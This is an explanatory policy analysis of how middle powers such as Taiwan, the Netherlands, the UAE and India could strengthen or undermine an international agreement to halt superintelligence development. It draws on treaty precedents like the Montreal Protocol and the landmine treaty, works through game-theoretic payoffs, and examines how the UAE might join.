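A state left out of an AI agreement could weaken it, as France weakened the pause in nuclear tests. The risk is greatest with secondary powers, meaning states other than the United States, China and Russia that have enough chips, computing centres, AI firms, nuclear weapons or diplomatic influence to determine whether an agreement succeeds.

### What secondary powers could withhold or spoil

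| Group | Examples | What they could withhold | What they could spoil | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of chips and chip machinery | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | New chips, memory and machines | Controls on sales to outsiders | Reliance on American technology and protection |
| Hosts of large computing centres | United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia | Land, energy and money | Limits on training, by renting chips to forbidden projects | Washington can stop the supply of chips |
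| States with strong AI firms or research | Britain, France, India | Researchers and testers | Limits on research, by welcoming developers who want fewer rules | Few chips of their own |
| Other nuclear powers | Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | A promise to keep AI out of launch decisions | Everyone's safety, through a mistaken launch | Small arsenals |
| Populous states | India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | Recognition that the rules are fair | Support for the agreement at the UN | Little computing power |

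India has nuclear weapons, many AI researchers and more people than any other country, so the founders of an agreement could hardly find a substitute. The five populous states in the table together have about 30% of the world's people. The six other nuclear powers have roughly 1,000 usable warheads between them, so they matter for a rule on nuclear command even if they never train a large model.

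Some of these countries could also help the three powers check on each other. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which offers about $10 million for work on the subject, suggests that these countries act as independent evaluators and neutral inspectors. Inspectors from a third country might ease American fears of Chinese copying, but Beijing would probably not see a close American ally as neutral.

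### A few suppliers and many customers

The supply chain for AI chips gives a handful of countries unusual influence. The shares below are for 2025 or later.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Light-sensitive chemicals for those machines | Japanese companies | About 90% |
| Manufacturing AI processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost all |
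| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all, with about four-fifths from the two Korean companies |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | Over 60% of the world's AI computing power |

China is trying to copy each step, but MIRI describes its progress as slow. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined an agreement, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

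Existing chips would keep working if the suppliers stopped deliveries. But at the present rate of growth, a nine-month halt would leave the world with about half the AI computing power it would otherwise have had.

The supplier countries would find it hard to use this power against Washington. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in California, and the United States has already pressed the Dutch government to limit sales to China. Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not treat their positions in the supply chain as leverage, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) is more favourable to using leverage, and considers it most valuable in futures where AI threatens these countries most.

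In June 2026, American allies were reminded that they depend on the United States for access to advanced AI and that Washington can quickly cut it off. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model at the time, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, Winter-Levy recounts, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Washington later lifted the restrictions.

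Some of these countries are trying to build up their own computing power:

| Project | Planned size | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus in Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts, including the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE | First 0.2 gigawatts expected in 2026 |
| EU "gigafactories" | Up to seven sites, for about €30 billion | First sites expected around mid-2028 |
| Noetra, a Japanese project for robotics and industrial AI | About 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips | First major model around fiscal year 2028 |

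The Abu Dhabi figures come from EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, and the others from Brookings. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus would have about three to four times the capacity of all Russia's data centres. The European plan is small compared with American companies' spending. Brookings notes that five of them may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

More computing power does not necessarily make a state more independent. Noetra's chips will be American, as will most of those in the Gulf. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes the region's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia that turmoil at the company now threatens to complicate.

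### Why holding out becomes more attractive

Suppose the United States, China and 20 other countries stop training larger models. A country that stays out could benefit from their restraint in several steps, most of which MIRI describes:

1. Companies in member countries pay for inspections and give up some products. Companies elsewhere do neither, so they can charge less or offer more capable models.
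2. Investors and researchers move to where they can still do the work. Only a small number of people can advance frontier AI, so even a few arrivals would help the outsider a great deal.
3. Companies in member countries quietly move forbidden research abroad, or lobby their own governments to leave.
4. Members have to pay for monitoring the outsider. The cost is highest at the beginning, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work.
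5. A member that doubts anyone can stop the outside project may abandon the agreement and start racing again.

Each state that joins makes staying out more profitable for the others, because more companies and researchers are looking for somewhere to move. Even hints of a restriction can have this effect. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, reported in November that uncertainty over American policy could give Gulf technology companies an advantage.

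The economist Scott Barrett studied a similar problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) by asking which treaties would hold together without anyone to enforce them. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A simple version has 20 identical states. A state that restrains itself pays 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all 20 did so, each would be better off by 20 − 3.5 = 16.5. Yet the largest self-enforcing treaty has only four members:

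| Members | Payoff for a member | Payoff for a member that leaves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 | 0, because the other three would lose by continuing and so they stop | The treaty holds |
| 5 | 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 | 4, because the other four carry on | One member leaves |

If each state's restraint produced a benefit of 2, the stable treaty would be even smaller, with two members, because two states would be enough to make restraint worthwhile. Barrett found that treaties can attract many members when they achieve little, but tend to stay small when cooperation would bring large gains.

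Superintelligence may not fit this model. In MIRI's view, a single careless project anywhere could cancel the benefits of everyone else's caution. A state capable of such a project cannot gain from the others' restraint while racing, because its own project would bring the danger back. If its leaders believe the danger is real, they are in something like the assurance game and have good reason to join, but if they doubt it, staying out seems to bring benefits with no downside. Barrett's model better describes most countries, which have too few chips to endanger anyone soon.

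Trade restrictions can change the calculation. Let k be the number of members, c the cost of restraint, g the business an outsider attracts for each member, and t the trade it loses for each member. Leaving aside the effect on safety, a state does better by joining if:

t × k > c + g × k

With c at 6 and g at 0.2, holding out is worth 8 when there are 10 members and 16 when there are 50, if members keep trading with outsiders. Restrictions reverse this once enough states have joined:

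| Trade lost for each member (t) | Members needed before joining pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.3 | More than 60 |
| 0.8 | More than 10 |

In practice, which countries join matters more than how many, because their economic weight differs greatly. A country that stayed out could do without AI trade with most countries, but it could hardly do without Taiwan's chips.

### The Montreal Protocol

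The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to protect the ozone layer, is the best-known success for this method. CFCs were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Twenty-four countries and the European Community initially signed. The treaty could take effect only when at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so no member had to limit CFCs almost alone.

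The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs. A manufacturer outside the protocol would therefore lose its best customers. Members could still trade with a non-member that proved it was following the rules. A similar provision in an AI agreement could suit Taiwan.

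The Montreal Protocol had about 30 parties when it took effect in 1989. China and India had not joined, and both wanted help with the cost of replacing CFCs. In 1990 the members created an aid fund, with $160 million for the first three years and $80 million more if China and India joined. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet the early limits. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined, and the protocol now has 198 parties. They have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it controls, and the fund has received more than $4 billion.

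In his later book *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett credits much of this to the trade measures. Members had a reason to carry out the threat, because shutting out foreign producers also protected their own. The aid fund mattered too, since China and India had declined the original terms. But they got a better offer by waiting, which set an awkward precedent.

AI would be harder to restrict than CFCs in two ways. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, but a country that wants superintelligence may accept no substitute. Customs officers can also stop chips at the border, just as they can stop refrigerators that contain CFCs, but people can download an open-weight model from anywhere.

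### What the founders could offer, and what it would cost them

One way to attract other states is to offer them access to models and computing power. MIRI suggests letting members use the coalition's data centres for beneficial work. Wilkinson and colleagues found that worries about access have made mid-sized countries less willing to support strict rules, and MIRI's proposal would address this. But after the cut-off in June, a government might want chips in its own territory or a treaty right to computing time. The founders would prefer remote access, which they could end after a breach.

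Sharing revenue would also give poorer countries a stake in an agreement, but the sums would have to be large. A levy of 1% on $200 billion of yearly AI revenue would raise $2 billion, about 30 cents for each person in the developing world. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention promised to share income from mining the deep seabed. The United States objected to the mining terms and has never joined, even though other countries rewrote them in 1994 to meet its concerns.

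Security guarantees have worked in at least one similar case. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, then ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 under American pressure that included threats to the alliance. But a country that gives a guarantee may have to go to war to honour it, and China would not accept a new American promise to defend Taiwan.

Giving other states a vote costs no money, but it reduces the founders' control. The voting rules of the committee that runs the Montreal Protocol's fund are a possible compromise. The committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, and a formal vote needs a two-thirds majority overall as well as a majority in each group, so either group can block a decision but no single country can. Washington and Beijing would have to give up their individual vetoes to adopt these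 rules.

Technical help is probably the cheapest way to persuade other states to join. Monitoring is expensive for a small country without a large intelligence service, so MIRI wants the founders to pay for most of the early work. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, only members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would contribute to the regular budget.

MIRI proposes penalizing outsiders not only by banning chip sales to them but also by restricting their supplies of raw materials and refusing imports of their AI services. Trade law would probably not prevent this. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, notes that world trade rules contain a broad exception for national security and that no trade panel has yet ruled on AI chip controls.

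The members would lose sales, and the outsiders would adapt. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which released a strong model at far lower cost than its American competitors despite the chip controls. According to the paper, DeepSeek did this through better use of memory and artificially generated training data, though the controls do limit Chinese companies' computing power. Chips also wear out, so an outsider that could not replace them would gradually fall behind in hardware.

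To join, chipmaking countries would need more than a promise of continued trade. Under the draft treaty, members could normally sell each other chips, but would need the whole Council's consent to sell chipmaking machines. *Article VI*, a commentary on an earlier version of the treaty, explains the concern that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world produced each year. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would therefore lose business by joining, and might reasonably ask for compensation.

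### Who should join first

| Order | Advantage | Likely problem | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China first | Covers about 82% of AI computing power from the start | Others reject terms they did not write | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Secondary powers first | Can begin while Washington and Beijing disagree | The leaders ignore it | Landmine treaty, 1997 |
| All at once | Nobody has to restrain itself while others wait | One dispute holds up everything | Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 |

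Canada and other mid-sized countries led the negotiations on the landmine treaty. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it, and about 160 belong to it today. The United States, China and Russia never joined. The treaty made mines less acceptable, and the United States stopped using them in most places for many years. But Russia used mines heavily in Ukraine, and by early 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left the treaty because they no longer felt safe without them. An AI treaty without the United States and China would be even more vulnerable, since all other countries combined have less than a fifth of the AI computing power.

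An agreement that started with the United States and China would quickly cover most AI chips, but other countries could then wait for a better offer, as China and India did over CFCs. To discourage this, the founders could publish their terms in advance and give less aid to countries that join late.

Negotiating with everyone at once removes the advantage of waiting but takes a long time. The Law of the Sea talks began in 1973, and the convention did not take effect until 1994. Modular agreements, which Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare before a crisis, could speed this up. For instance, a state could accept a shared emergency procedure without accepting limits on its laboratories. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that countries unprepared when a crisis comes will have the new rules imposed on them.

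A minimum membership, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, could combine some of these advantages. States would sign at different times, but the limits would bind nobody until the members had enough of the world's computing power. The United States and China, which together have 82%, could meet a threshold of 80% alone. To meet a threshold of 95%, they would need other countries with at least another 13%. This would give the larger hosts influence over the terms, but a few of them could delay the whole agreement.

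### Proposals for coalitions of middle powers

Most writers call these mid-sized countries "middle powers". The proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ mainly on whether middle powers should confront the leading states, compete with them or make themselves useful.

The most confrontational plan comes from the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. Middle powers would form a coalition to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. It would become active once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people. The European Union and India together would just about qualify. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada would have enough output but only about 9% of the people. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders and respond jointly to dangerous projects, first with sanctions and eventually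 with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan admirably honest but unworkable, because it has "no off-ramps" and any member could gain a lot by defecting. Leicht also sees no way the United States would let other countries dictate its AI policy, and thinks public attempts to do so have made Americans more hostile to international rules. A coalition could threaten defectors with heavy penalties, but it would probably stay together only if its governments believed that superintelligence threatened their own survival, and few of them act as if they do.

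Brookings prefers a coalition in which Japan, South Korea and Europe would build AI together, pooling computing centres, research and some large training runs, beginning with Noetra's work on robotics. Countries would get access in proportion to what they contributed, and major decisions would need a supermajority, so no member could dominate or block the rest. The partners already have some strengths. South Korea, for example, produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

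Money is the biggest difficulty. Brookings estimates that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. Brookings proposes to cover part of the gap with guaranteed government purchases, since public authorities in the EU already spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. The coalition would still depend on American chips. Its success would also create a problem for AI risk, because it would add another developer to the race.

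Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that allied democracies help the United States stay ahead of China and bargain for access and influence in return. Their bargaining power would last only as long as the United States needed them. If it gained a decisive lead, it could break its promises, the problem Fearon described between rising and declining states. The plan would also give China more reason to fear an agreement led by the United States and its allies.

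In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) advise middle powers to compete at using AI well in their governments and economies. This costs less than building frontier models, and might make a country richer and better prepared for accidents. But a hospital system that depends on a foreign model is more vulnerable to a cut-off like the one in June, and using AI well gives a country little influence over how American or Chinese companies develop it.

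Others favour smaller partnerships. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends groups of trusted countries with complementary strengths. In October, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) urged Britain to help organise such cooperation. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) reported that Canadian foreign-policy experts wanted Canada and the EU to adopt a Middle Power Charter, and argued for putting AI at the centre of it. These groups would be fairly easy to form but may be too weak to matter. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman objects that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

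China may see an opportunity in these countries' frustration. A Fudan University commentary describes American chip licensing as a system in which a country may need White House approval to build its own AI infrastructure. Wang's *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety* quotes a Chinese academic who wants Beijing to make its technology indispensable to middle powers. For now China can offer them good open-weight models but few advanced chips, so most countries cannot simply change suppliers.

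### How the United Arab Emirates might join

The UAE hosts American chips and trades heavily with China, so bringing it in would test an agreement between the two. On 10 July 2026 the United States began to let the UAE government and approved companies buy advanced AI chips without a licence. The approved companies include the Emirati company G42 and American firms operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States. According to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), G42 has to "become American" within nine months, and critics still fear it could rent its computing power to Beijing.

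If the UAE wanted to join an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, it would have 120 days to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, including the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections. It would have to update this register at least every 90 days and announce any movement of chips 14 days in advance. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction, since a government could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

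If the first 0.2 gigawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus ran on H100s, it would hold about 200,000 of them. Together they could perform 10^22 operations, the draft's threshold for monitoring, in about two minutes, and 10^24, its absolute limit, in about three and a half hours. Inspectors from the agreement's technical body would therefore have to check what the chips were doing as well as count them. Medium-sized training runs would also need the usual American and Chinese approval.

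The UAE would gain a more secure supply of chips, since it could normally buy them from other members. It could also still pursue much of the business it wants. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, hopes to export AI services, and the draft would still allow data centres to run existing models. But the UAE would have to give up training larger versions of its own Falcon models. It already gets American chips without a licence, so joining would be attractive mainly if it expected to lose that privilege by staying out.

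Washington might object to Chinese inspectors working near American companies' most valuable models. It would also want to keep its November rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

Beijing could reply that a fellow member should not have to turn away Chinese customers on American orders. It might also argue that a campus full of American chips, run partly by a company that has to become American, is American capacity abroad. This would matter a lot if the agreement limited each country's total computing power. One compromise would be to count the campus towards the American total and let Chinese companies rent part of it to run approved models under inspection.

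Either power could also obstruct the UAE after it joined. The technical body would have to approve each shipment of chips, and the United States or China could veto the approval. China could hold up Nvidia chips during a tariff dispute, and the United States could do the same to Huawei chips. The UAE would have reason to ask that shipments be approved automatically after a fixed period unless inspectors had reported a breach.

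It would also want to know whether Saudi Arabia would join. If only one of them joined, customers who disliked inspections could move their work to the other, at least until that country's chips wore out. Both would find the rules easier to accept if their accessions took effect on the same day.
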